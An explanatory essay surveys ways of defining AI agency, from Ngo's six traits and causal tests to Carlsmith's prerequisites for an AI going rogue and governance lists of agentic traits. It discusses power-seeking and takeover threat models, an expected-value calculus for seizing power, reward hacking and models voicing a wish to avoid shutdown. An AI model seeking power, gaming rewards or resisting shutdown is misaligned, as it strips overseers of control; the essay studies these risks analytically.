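# Multidimensional accounts of AI agency in safety and governance writing

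## Why some writers gave up on a single definition of agency

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and agency is the property of acting in that way. Writers on AI safety and regulation often use the term because many of the harms they worry about come from systems that pursue goals with little supervision, but they disagree on what the term covers. Since about 2020, some have stopped looking for a single property that makes something an agent. They instead list several traits, such as planning or autonomy (acting without outside direction), and a system can have more or less of each.

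Nearly everyone would say that a pocket calculator is not an agent, and that a coding system is one if it can take a request to fix a bug, read and edit the files, run the tests, and try something else when they fail. The literature is divided over chatbots, which answer a question in text and wait for the next one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) excludes basic chatbots because merely turning an input into an output makes no lasting change to the surroundings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) counts ChatGPT-3.5, without any tools, among four existing "agentic AI systems" whose properties it charts. A traditional definition settles only whether a chatbot is an agent, not whether it is less of an agent than the coding system.

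A single definition of agency gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Having four equal sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since every rhombus has them. Having four equal sides and a right angle is sufficient. In a single-property definition of agency, one property is both necessary and sufficient, so every agent has it and everything that has it is an agent. That property may come in degrees, as temperature does, so wanting to call one system more of an agent than another is not by itself a reason to prefer a list of properties.

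### Three definitions and Ngo's complaints

In 2020, Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, considered three definitions that each relied on a single property before proposing six traits. He wanted to know what it means for a system to have a goal, rather than just be good at something its designers or evolution selected for. Insects, for example, sustain elaborate societies by instinct, without understanding what their instincts achieve.

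One candidate definition comes from decision theory, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its classic form. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent is whatever chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Ngo objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of outputs a system produced and 0 to everything else, which makes even a broken calculator a perfect maximiser. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, to which an observer can always ascribe the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. They also cite a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a system's reward from its behaviour: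 a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the system does. Ngo argues that a definition this permissive gives no guidance about what a powerful AI would do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, which counts a system as an agent if observers can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this method taking the "intentional stance". In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore restrict the word "agent" to systems whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. That excludes the switch,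 but it makes agency depend partly on how much the observer knows about the mechanism.

Ngo objects that Dennett's intentional stance yields predictions only if the observer already has some idea which goals the system is likely to have. We have that idea for people and familiar machines, but a theory of agency should explain whether it carries over to a neural network with a trillion parameters. He adds that neither Dennett's framework nor the decision theorists' accounts for bounded rationality, where a system tries to reach a goal without taking the best action.

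This pushed Ngo towards definitions based on what happens inside a system. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo thought this definition promising but questioned the phrase "explicitly represents", because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also fails to distinguish a planner, such as a human, from gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments that each slightly reduce the error.

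### Replies on behalf of a single property

Defenders of a single property can answer much of this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. It defines goal-directedness as the degree to which behaviour is organised around bringing about certain outcomes, and measures it by comparing two predictions of what a system will do. The first treats the system's choices as uniformly random. The second assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much more accurate the second prediction is than the first, at whichever level of competence fits best.

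In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, at even odds, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model also gives an 80 per cent chance that the mouse will walk towards the cheese, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The average for a model that gives each direction even odds is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

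The 80 per cent mouse gets a score even though it isn't optimal, so the measure allows for bounded rationality. Trivial utility functions are also much less of a problem, because MacDermott and colleagues can measure goal-directedness towards chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. If the goal is unknown, their method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. This only partly answers Ngo's worry about prior knowledge, because their experiments used a grid of four squares by ten and they warn that the computation may be intractable for large problems.

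The chatbot is still hard to score. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A plain chatbot produces only text, so someone has to decide which effect of that text to measure. Scores are also hard to compare across systems, because the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options. A coding agent might outscore the mouse just because it has more choices to make.

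The best reply, in my opinion-free terms of what it explains, is the causal account of Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*.

Kenton and colleagues' definition covers the most cases with one test. Under it, a system is an agent when it would change how it acts if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

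The test is an experiment in which a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, on ice, and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice depends on the consequences. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its further effects and checks whether the mouse still responds to changes in it. Once position no longer affects the chance of cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese.

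Checking for adaptation doesn't require anyone to look for an explicitly represented objective, and it excludes accidental successes like the rock. Replying to Ngo, Kenton and colleagues write that the systems he has in mind are agents in a much stronger sense than the one they use. They add that each trait on his list is open to interpretation, whereas adaptation offers a test of whether a system's influence on something is goal-directed.

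The test sometimes gives odd results. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Likewise, a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent once training ends, while the training process is. That would hardly satisfy Ngo, who wanted to distinguish planners from gradient descent. By the same reasoning, the calculator fails by itself and passes together with its engineers. A coding agent passes on its own if it stops using a command after reading that the command now deletes files. A chatbot that changes its answer when told what the answer will cause probably passes too. The test gives only a yes or a no, so it does not rank the two if both pass.

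The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model omits what a system is really pursuing, the procedure labels the causes of that omitted variable as the goal. Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They require an agent to meet four conditions: having a boundary between itself and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these depends on a prior choice of reference frame, which they regard as arbitrary. "Arbitrary" may be too strong, since they leave open that predictive power could guide the choice. In any case, the argument does not favour lists of graded properties over a single definition, because grading adaptation from low to high requires a frame just as much as asking whether it is present.

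Even the causal researchers ended up using several dimensions. In a blog post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness and call adaptation its most important feature, but they go on to list eight dimensions: degrees of freedom, influence, four aspects of adaptation (speed, effectiveness, robustness, and how readily the system takes on new goals), coherence and self-preservation. They need these dimensions to compare systems. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more coherent than humans but has far fewer degrees of freedom, a difference that a yes-or-no classification would not show.

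### The lists of the 1990s

In the 1990s, programmers had begun to call all sorts of software "agents", and researchers made similar lists to define the word. Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Their "weak notion" of agency has four properties: autonomy, social ability (communicating with other agents and possibly people), reactivity to the environment, and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal). A stronger notion adds human-like concepts such as belief and intention. Authors "sometimes" discuss further attributes, including mobility across a network and truthfulness. A system must have all four core properties to be an agent in the weak sense, so the weak notion is a traditional definition laid out as a list.

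In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten rival definitions and repeatedly asked whether each would count a payroll program as an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later through its actions. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and stops. The calculator fails for the same reasons. A thermostat passes, which they accept as a strange result at the extremes. The coding agent passes easily because its edits change the files it reads next. The chatbot is again hard to classify because its replies influence what the user types, but it does nothing between messages.

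Franklin and Graesser list nine properties and require the same four of every agent: it must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. The other five (communicative, learning, mobile, flexible, having a character) only distinguish kinds of agents. Communication is therefore optional, although Wooldridge and Jennings require it of every agent.

Only Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, comes close to dropping fixed requirements. Nwana saw no chance of a consensus definition and preferred to treat "agent" as an umbrella term. He names three primary attributes, autonomy, learning and cooperation, but does not claim that the set is necessary or sufficient. He draws them as overlapping areas and counts as agents only the systems that fall where areas overlap. This excludes most expert systems, which are largely autonomous but typically neither cooperate nor learn. Read literally,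 any two of the three attributes are enough and no single one is required, which makes agency a cluster concept (one that applies to whatever has enough of several features). But Nwana cautions that the distinctions are matters of emphasis, and he knew of no actual system that cooperated and learned without being autonomous, so in practice autonomy was always present.

### A definition underneath the list

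Some recent authors combine a definition with a list. Bent sets three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, and a record of the state of the environment that persists between interactions. Only systems that meet all three are graded on five dimensions, including goal complexity, so the pursuit of goals is both an entry requirement and a scale. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise requires five elements, from standing intent to revision after feedback, and calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". Yet the elements may be present only as "partial structures", so meeting the minimum is itself a matter of degree. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) is more modest, offering a testable necessary condition without endorsing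 any definition. Such a test can rule out the calculator, but it cannot establish that the coding system is an agent.

Ngo set no such minimum, and he offered his traits as a good starting point, not as a precise or complete account. There is a case for stopping there, because a regulator who knows how much supervision a system receives and what it can change may not also need to decide whether it is an agent. But choosing to list planning and not processing speed relies on some idea of what agency is. Spelling out that idea would produce a definition, so it is unclear whether any such list removes the need for one or only postpones it.

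## Lists of mental abilities in alignment writing

In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), Ngo drew up his six traits to help answer how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, might come to have more power than people do. People might give it that power. An AGI might want power for its own sake. Or it might seek power as a means to something else, the possibility that writers on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) have discussed most.

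Those writers usually rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and an AI with the goal of beating the stock market could both benefit from more computers. Ngo accepts this but thinks it is a reason to worry only about systems whose final goals are large enough for extra power to help, and which pursue that power even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. He doubts that even humans show this clearly. Our species took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each extended their influence a little, for instance by inventing a slightly better tool.

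In "AGI Safety from First Principles", Richard Ngo breaks what he calls "goal-directed agency" down into self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and he treats each as a spectrum.

### The six traits

A self-aware system, in Ngo's sense, understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world, whether or not it is conscious. In people, intelligence seems inseparable from a first-person perspective, but an AGI that learned from abstract, third-person data might build a sophisticated model of the world that leaves itself out. Ngo suggests that this could happen with a very advanced language model or physics model. Such a system might forecast a bank run accurately without knowing that publishing the forecast could start one.

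Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. Highly intelligent systems will be able to do this but may not always do so. Developers might train a system to consider only certain kinds of plan, which is the aim of "myopic" training. A question-answering system might only ever plan which subproblem to solve next. A commenter replied that a system limited to certain plans could still be goal-directed, and that the restriction mainly makes deceptive plans harder to carry out. Ngo agreed that such a system could still be goal-directed, but he thinks the restriction makes it less so. In his view, people are less goal-directed because they often consider only things they have seen others do.

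In ethics, consequentialism is the view that only an action's consequences determine its moral value. Ngo uses the term more loosely, for a system that chooses between plans mainly by the value of their outcomes. He expects it in systems whose training rewards depend on the state of the world. Someone who refuses to tell a profitable lie departs from it, and he notes that humans often obey such rules. One commenter thought this understated how far humans are from consequentialism, since we also act from habit, instinct, imitation of others, or enjoyment of the activity itself.

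Ngo singles out the trait he calls scale as crucial for AIs that act in the real world. A system has it if its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the later effects of its actions. Because developers train AIs in small environments, a large-scale goal would have to arise by generalisation, but Ngo thinks this could easily happen. Some people try to change the whole world over centuries, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about that.

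The comments show that scale is also the least settled of the six. When someone asked what "sensitive" meant, Ngo answered that differences in expected long-term outcomes sometimes change what the system does now. That is a low bar, and the commenter pointed out that a system that favours the long term once is very different from one that always does. Elsewhere, Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be a bad name, because the trait depends on how the agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. For example, someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if they discover that this somehow requires world peace, because they only had the goal within ordinary limits. A large-scale goal is then one that the agent pursues regardless of context. This makes it hard to say whether scale belongs to an agent's goals or to its agency. A third commenter compared a system that proves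 a theorem by thinking about it with one that first turns the galaxy into a supercomputer, and argued that the two have the same goal but different amounts of agency.

A coherent system is unified behind the single plan it judges best. People lack this when their impulses conflict with their considered aims, or when their goals change a lot over time. An AGI might have similar trouble if it developed separate modules. Ngo finds coherence easiest to picture in groups, which vary in how similar their members' goals are and how well the members coordinate. He thinks a group of AIs could be much more agentic than any of its members, but that competition between them during training would make the group less coherent. He told a commenter that a coherent system can change its goals over time, but must keep a goal for more than a few minutes. *Goal-Directedness*, LessWrong's index of posts on the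 subject, includes a later attempt by Ngo and a co-author to measure coherence in toy environments.

Flexibility is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change. It is close to the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues use as their only test of agency. An inflexible agent might develop where one initial plan usually suffices, or where planning takes time away from acting. Ngo calls such an agent "sphexish", after the digger wasp that, in the standard story, repeats its nest-checking routine every time an experimenter moves its prey. He also imagines many AIs that work out a plan together, so that any one of them can carry it out but none can rethink it very well alone. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits, which are quick and take little effort but are rigid, from goal-directed behaviour, which takes more thought and copes better with change.

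Another commenter complained that the list leaves out emotion. The commenter argued that every creature known to have goals also has feelings such as pain, pleasure or attachment, and that an AI without any sense of depending on other living things could be more dangerous for that reason. The omission makes the list less complete as a description of animal agency. But compassion and concern for other creatures affect what an agent is trying to achieve, which Ngo deliberately keeps separate from how agentic it is.

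### From calculators to AGI

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers when traffic builds up, and it may have some of the other traits very slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. A question-answering system, which alignment writers call an oracle, could lack either planning or consequentialism. The traditional picture of AGI has all six traits, which would make it capable of seeking power as a means to its goals.

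These judgements are rough, and Ngo offers no procedure for reaching them, but they show why he wanted several dimensions. Neither a calculator nor an imagined oracle that answers questions beyond any human expert is fully agentic. The oracle, though, could be highly intelligent and self-aware without ever choosing between plans by their outcomes. A coding agent like the one described earlier, which revises its approach when the tests fail, would presumably score well on planning and flexibility. It might score low on scale if nothing beyond finishing the task affects its choices.

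Ngo argues that intelligence does not automatically bring agency. He thinks a very intelligent system can acquire the six traits more easily, but that training has to select for them. In 2020, he could imagine language models learning to answer questions no human could while having none of the six. He compares such models to the human visual system, which does sophisticated processing without being very goal-directed in its own right. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what humans find hardest is often easiest for AI, and vice versa. If it holds here, scientific research might be easier to automate than wanting something.

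Ngo also gives reasons to expect highly agentic AI. Humans developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and developers who train AI the same way will reward systems that think far ahead. Competition between many agents could add to the pressure, since each would need to out-plan the others. Economic incentives also favour agency, because the broader the task, the more useful it is to have a system that works out for itself how to do it. If several training methods could produce AGI, Ngo expects developers to favour whichever produces the most agentic systems. An AI that can modify itself would also have a reason to become more agentic, because this would help it achieve its goals.

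Having all six traits is neither necessary nor sufficient for power-seeking in general. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence, while an AI that wants power for its own sake might seek it despite lacking many of the traits. The list describes the sort of system for which power would be a useful means to its goals. Predicting whether such a system would be dangerous also requires knowing what those goals are.

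### An optimiser under another name

Ngo rejected Hubinger and colleagues' search-based definition of an optimiser, but one commenter thought his list of abilities reintroduced it. A system with self-awareness, planning and consequentialism knows that it is part of the world, considers many plans and picks the one with the best outcome. The commenter called this "an optimizer in disguise". Listing the abilities separately doesn't remove the original difficulty, because the system still needs an objective for judging outcomes.

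Ngo partly conceded the point. He said the idea still needed much more clarification, but that he had objected to the explicit representation of an objective function, "whatever that means". His own account relies on the system representing the values of its choices, and he wasn't sure how much of an improvement that was. The commenter replied that "explicit representation" is at least obviously odd, which gives people a reason to fix it, whereas essentially the same idea is easier to overlook in Ngo's version.

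Ngo's distinction has some merit. A person can prefer one flat to another without having a formula for scoring flats, so representing the value of particular choices requires less than representing an objective. He also allows goals to refer to any concept the system has, including rules of conduct and its own thought processes, and he warned the same commenter that talking about utility functions here creates "an illusion of mathematical transparency". The three traits also exclude some systems that Hubinger's definition includes. Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well, but it lacks self-awareness and planning because it has no model of itself as part of the world and doesn't compare long sequences of actions.

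But the commenter is right that Ngo has not explained where a system's valuations come from or how an observer would find them. Without that explanation, nobody can grade consequentialism from a network's internals, and grading it from behaviour would bring back the problem that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grading scale and coherence also requires knowing which outcomes the system cares about and which plan it considers best.

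### Carlsmith's prerequisites

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up nearly the same question in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He lists conditions that must all hold for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended, and groups them into prerequisites of agency, motivation and incentive.

Under Carlsmith's conditions for agency, an AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. Its planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, because a language model might be able to plan while its output comes from some other process. Ngo also noticed this gap between having an ability and using it. The AI must be coherent enough to finish the plan it chose and not abandon it for other priorities. Its search must also include a plan that involves going rogue. For that, the AI must understand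 the world well enough to recognise a route to power and what the power would be good for, but even an AI with this understanding might never consider such a plan.

The motivation prerequisites correspond to Ngo's consequentialism and scale. Carlsmith requires only that the AI care "at least a little" about the outcomes of its actions. Its time horizon must also be long enough for it to gain power and then use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time. The horizon required therefore depends on how fast the AI can work. A system that could seize and use resources in an hour would need a much shorter horizon than one that would take a year.

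The incentive prerequisite is that going rogue must be the better choice overall, given everything the AI cares about. Carlsmith thinks earlier arguments, including some of his own, were too vague on this point. It isn't enough that power would be useful for something. He compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative, and names four factors besides the chance of success: how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it values the power it would gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion).

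His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 10, the money and life on the run at 40, the lying and stealing at −15, and failure at −20. Theft then has an expected value of 0.5 × (40 − 15) + 0.5 × (−20) = 2.5, which is less than 10, so she stays in her job. If her chance of success rises to 90 per cent while her character and ability to plan stay the same, the expected value becomes 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × (−20) = 20.5, and she steals.

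Carlsmith distinguishes shaping an AI's motivations from shaping its options. Societies do both when they teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock the safe. He thinks alignment researchers have focused too much on extremes, such as AIs we could trust with any amount of power, or precautions that would work however bad an AI's motives were.

The traditional argument for expecting AI takeover assumes a superintelligent AI with so large an advantage that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. In this framework, even a slight preference for the result could then be enough to motivate takeover, because failure is so unlikely that aversion to it hardly matters, and an AI with inhibitions about one route can probably find another that it minds less. Carlsmith considers such an advantage worryingly plausible but avoidable, and without it he finds the case for the incentive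 prerequisite much less clear. He is more confident about the agency and motivation prerequisites. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of them, and developers are aiming for most of them anyway because a good artificial employee has to plan, follow through and care about results. The time horizon is harder to predict, since many useful tasks are short but others, such as helping a company grow over five years, are long.

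### Three pillars

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that leading companies now concentrate on building general-purpose agents, which fits Carlsmith's remark about artificial employees and is much as Ngo had expected. They propose developing a powerful system that isn't an agent, so they need to know what to leave out. They list only three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree.

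Intelligence here means acquiring knowledge, reasoning with it and using memory efficiently. It includes planning, a kind of reasoning about which sequence of actions will work best. Ngo's traits, by contrast, are abilities that a system needs for agency in addition to intelligence, so he could imagine a highly intelligent system with very little agency.

Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to bring about outcomes. They are hardly a mental ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has "zero affordances". That person could have every one of Ngo's traits. Zero is too strong, since many locked-in patients communicate through eye movements. Bengio and colleagues also observe that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still act through the people who talk to it. Internet access widens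 its reach enormously. Human hackers already do great damage over the internet, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Goal-directedness is the hardest pillar to define. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, when nothing beforehand favoured either. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier that learns to assign accurate probabilities to labels has no such preference, but acquires one if its designers give errors on one label twice the weight. Likewise, a language model that only models human text isn't goal-directed, but further training to follow instructions and please human raters typically makes it so.

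The definition counts only preferences about the environment, so it excludes the plain classifier's preference for accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues regard fitting the data as a natural consequence of making observations, not an arbitrary choice. This works as long as the answers don't affect what the system is predicting. A published election forecast can affect the vote, and a system that benefited from making its forecasts come true would have a reason to influence the result. To address this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

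Bengio and colleagues call an entity agentic if it can make choices in all three respects, or pillars, and they hold that the dangers they describe require all three. They say that removing one pillar is enough to eliminate agency and should prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" nevertheless restricts two, because safety calls for redundancy and agency "is not binary but comes in degrees". One component would model the world by generating explanatory theories, and a second would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would have no goals about the world, and its only actions would be its estimates.

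That caution is sensible, but if every pillar is a matter of degree, reducing one does not necessarily remove it, and Bengio and colleagues don't specify how far a developer must reduce it. The degree also depends on what surrounds the system. A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and report back what happened. Together, the user and the model would form an agent even though the model had no goals, which is why Bengio and colleagues want safeguards on the model's use as well as its design.

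### Degrees and requirements

The three accounts overlap a good deal in what they cover, but similar features do different work in them.

| Feature | Ngo | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A graded trait | Required, and must drive behaviour | Part of intelligence |
| Preferences about outcomes | Consequentialism, graded | Required, at least a little | Goal-directedness, graded |
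| Long-term concern | Scale, graded | Long enough to gain and use power | No separate pillar |
| Coherence | A graded trait | Enough to carry out the chosen plan | A persistent state that keeps track of the goal |
| Awareness of its situation | Self-awareness, graded | Enough to consider going rogue | Arises from all three pillars together |
| Adapting plans | Flexibility, graded | No separate condition | No separate pillar |
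| Power to act | Not on the list | One of the things that set incentives | Affordances, graded |

Only Ngo treats the traits purely as matters of degree. He counts a system as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them, so a weakness in one need not disqualify it. Carlsmith states requirements, and a single missing prerequisite would prevent the kind of power-seeking he has in mind. But his use of words such as "adequate" and "sufficiently" shows that he sets thresholds on qualities that come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues also treat their pillars as matters of degree, but hold that danger requires all of them.

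The difference between Ngo's and Carlsmith's accounts matters most to someone who wants to make a system safer. On Ngo's account, an AI that plans very well but loses track of its goal within minutes has somewhat less agency. On Carlsmith's, it probably can't carry out a long power grab, though it might manage one that takes seconds. Both could be right, because Ngo is describing agency and Carlsmith is describing what one danger depends on. Carlsmith's requirements are easier to defend because they are requirements for a definite outcome.

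Some writing from 2026 moves away from lists of abilities. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) places everything from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models on one continuum of goal-directedness. It proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or contains a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues also replaces several traits with one, but its score depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour, not on finding a mechanism. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), however, keeps a list and turns it into a minimum requirement.

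Testing for stored goals addresses the weakness the commenter found in Ngo's account by giving researchers something to look for when they ask what a system values. It would also be relevant to the persistent state that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for having a goal. But even a thermostat stores information about a preferred state without posing a risk of seeking power, so a positive result would still leave open how far ahead the system plans and what it can do.

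## Lists of traits of deployed systems in governance writing

What an AI system can do depends partly on things outside it, such as which accounts it can log in to and whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. In 2023, two groups of researchers included factors like these in their lists of traits. Both wanted to prevent harm from systems that act with little supervision. People with that aim often cannot inspect a system's reasoning but may be able to find out what tools and permissions it has.

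Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They name four characteristics that each increase a system's agency, particularly in combination.

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
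- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long period.

"Underspecification" refers to a system's ability to succeed when the request is vague, so giving a calculator a vague request does not make it more of an agent. Because the third definition says "as if", an observer can judge goal-directedness from behaviour, without finding an objective inside the system. This avoids the trouble Ngo had with "explicitly represents", but it brings back the worry that some objective fits almost any behaviour. The fourth definition is so broad that, read literally, a climate model has some degree of long-term planning because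 it forecasts temperatures decades ahead, even though it plans nothing.

Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency with the task of compiling a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, click on the results, read the papers, look through their bibliographies, note what matters and edit the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could browse the web, could already do this to some extent. Such a system saves the user the work of choosing relevant papers but also takes away their control over that choice.

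In the example, underspecification clearly rises, because the user gives a topic instead of a long series of instructions. Planning also rises, because the system chooses which paper to open next based on what it has already found. Directness rises in that nobody intervenes between the request and the finished text, although the review still affects the world only through its readers. It is less clear that goal-directedness changes much, since a search engine also ranks its results by a measurable standard.

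### Principals and agents

Three of the four characteristics come from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a homeowner, gives a task to an agent, such as a builder. The builder acts on the house directly (directness of impact), the job may take months (long-term planning), and the homeowner does not explain how to lay each pipe (underspecification). The two also have different information and incentives. The builder knows how good the pipes behind the wall are and may save money by using cheap ones. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent.

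Goal-directedness comes from AI research rather than economics. Chan and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in which a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. Economists don't need to list this trait, because they take for granted that a builder has interests. With software, someone has to establish that it pursues anything at all. If it does, the economists' problem applies here too, because the objective a developer trains into a system may differ from what people want from it.

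The theory also helps explain why these three traits matter for governance, since each removes one of the principal's means of control. Underspecification leaves the method to the agent, directness removes the chance to stop an action before it takes effect, and a long plan can delay any judgment of the result.

### Anticipating harms

Chan and colleagues wrote for researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, who had documented many harms from algorithms in areas such as policing and health care. They wanted these researchers to anticipate harms from systems that companies were still building. Their list of traits is meant to identify those systems, and several of the harms they discuss follow from particular traits.

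Long-term planning is a problem in recommendation systems that companies train to keep people engaged over weeks or months. Such a system has an incentive to change users' preferences as well as satisfy them. Each recommendation may look harmless, so the damage can build up slowly and be hard to trace. Meta, YouTube and Spotify have already deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

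A goal-directed system can engage in "reward hacking", which means exploiting the way its designers measure success. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score drove its boat off the course and circled indefinitely, scoring well without finishing the race. Underspecification gives a system more room to find such solutions. This freedom also has benefits. Chan and colleagues cite move 37, which baffled observers when the program AlphaGo played it on its way to beating the Go champion Lee Sedol.

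Directness matters most for what they call collective disempowerment. Organisations may hand decisions to AI one after another, each judging that its own step carries little risk, until people can no longer govern their communities or learn the reasons for decisions. Alternatively, power may concentrate in the few companies that can afford to build the most agentic systems.

The evidence for some of these claims was thin in 2023. CoastRunners is a game, and many of the social media harms that Chan and colleagues mention do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. They also cite experiments in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown, but warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. They therefore propose metrics for agency, so that researchers can test whether agency is associated with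 harm. They also suggest a possible threshold of agency above which a system would not be allowed to operate in sectors such as energy, finance or criminal justice.

### Agenticness

The second list appeared later in 2023 in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by a group at OpenAI (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023). The paper defines a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It divides agenticness into four components and gives a comparison for each.

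| Component | Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard would the goal be for a human, and how wide a range of goals can the system achieve? | A classifier that labels questions as being about law or programming | A system that correctly answers those questions |
| Environmental complexity | How complex are the surroundings in which it can succeed? | A system that plays only chess expertly | A system that plays any board game expertly |
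| Adaptability | How well does it react to novel or unexpected circumstances? | Automated customer service that follows fixed rules | A human customer service representative |
| Independent execution | How far can it reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision? | A traditional car | A car that can drive itself under certain conditions |

Goal complexity can include how reliable, fast or safe the result has to be. An environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several people with a stake in the outcome, requires work over a long period or calls for several external tools.

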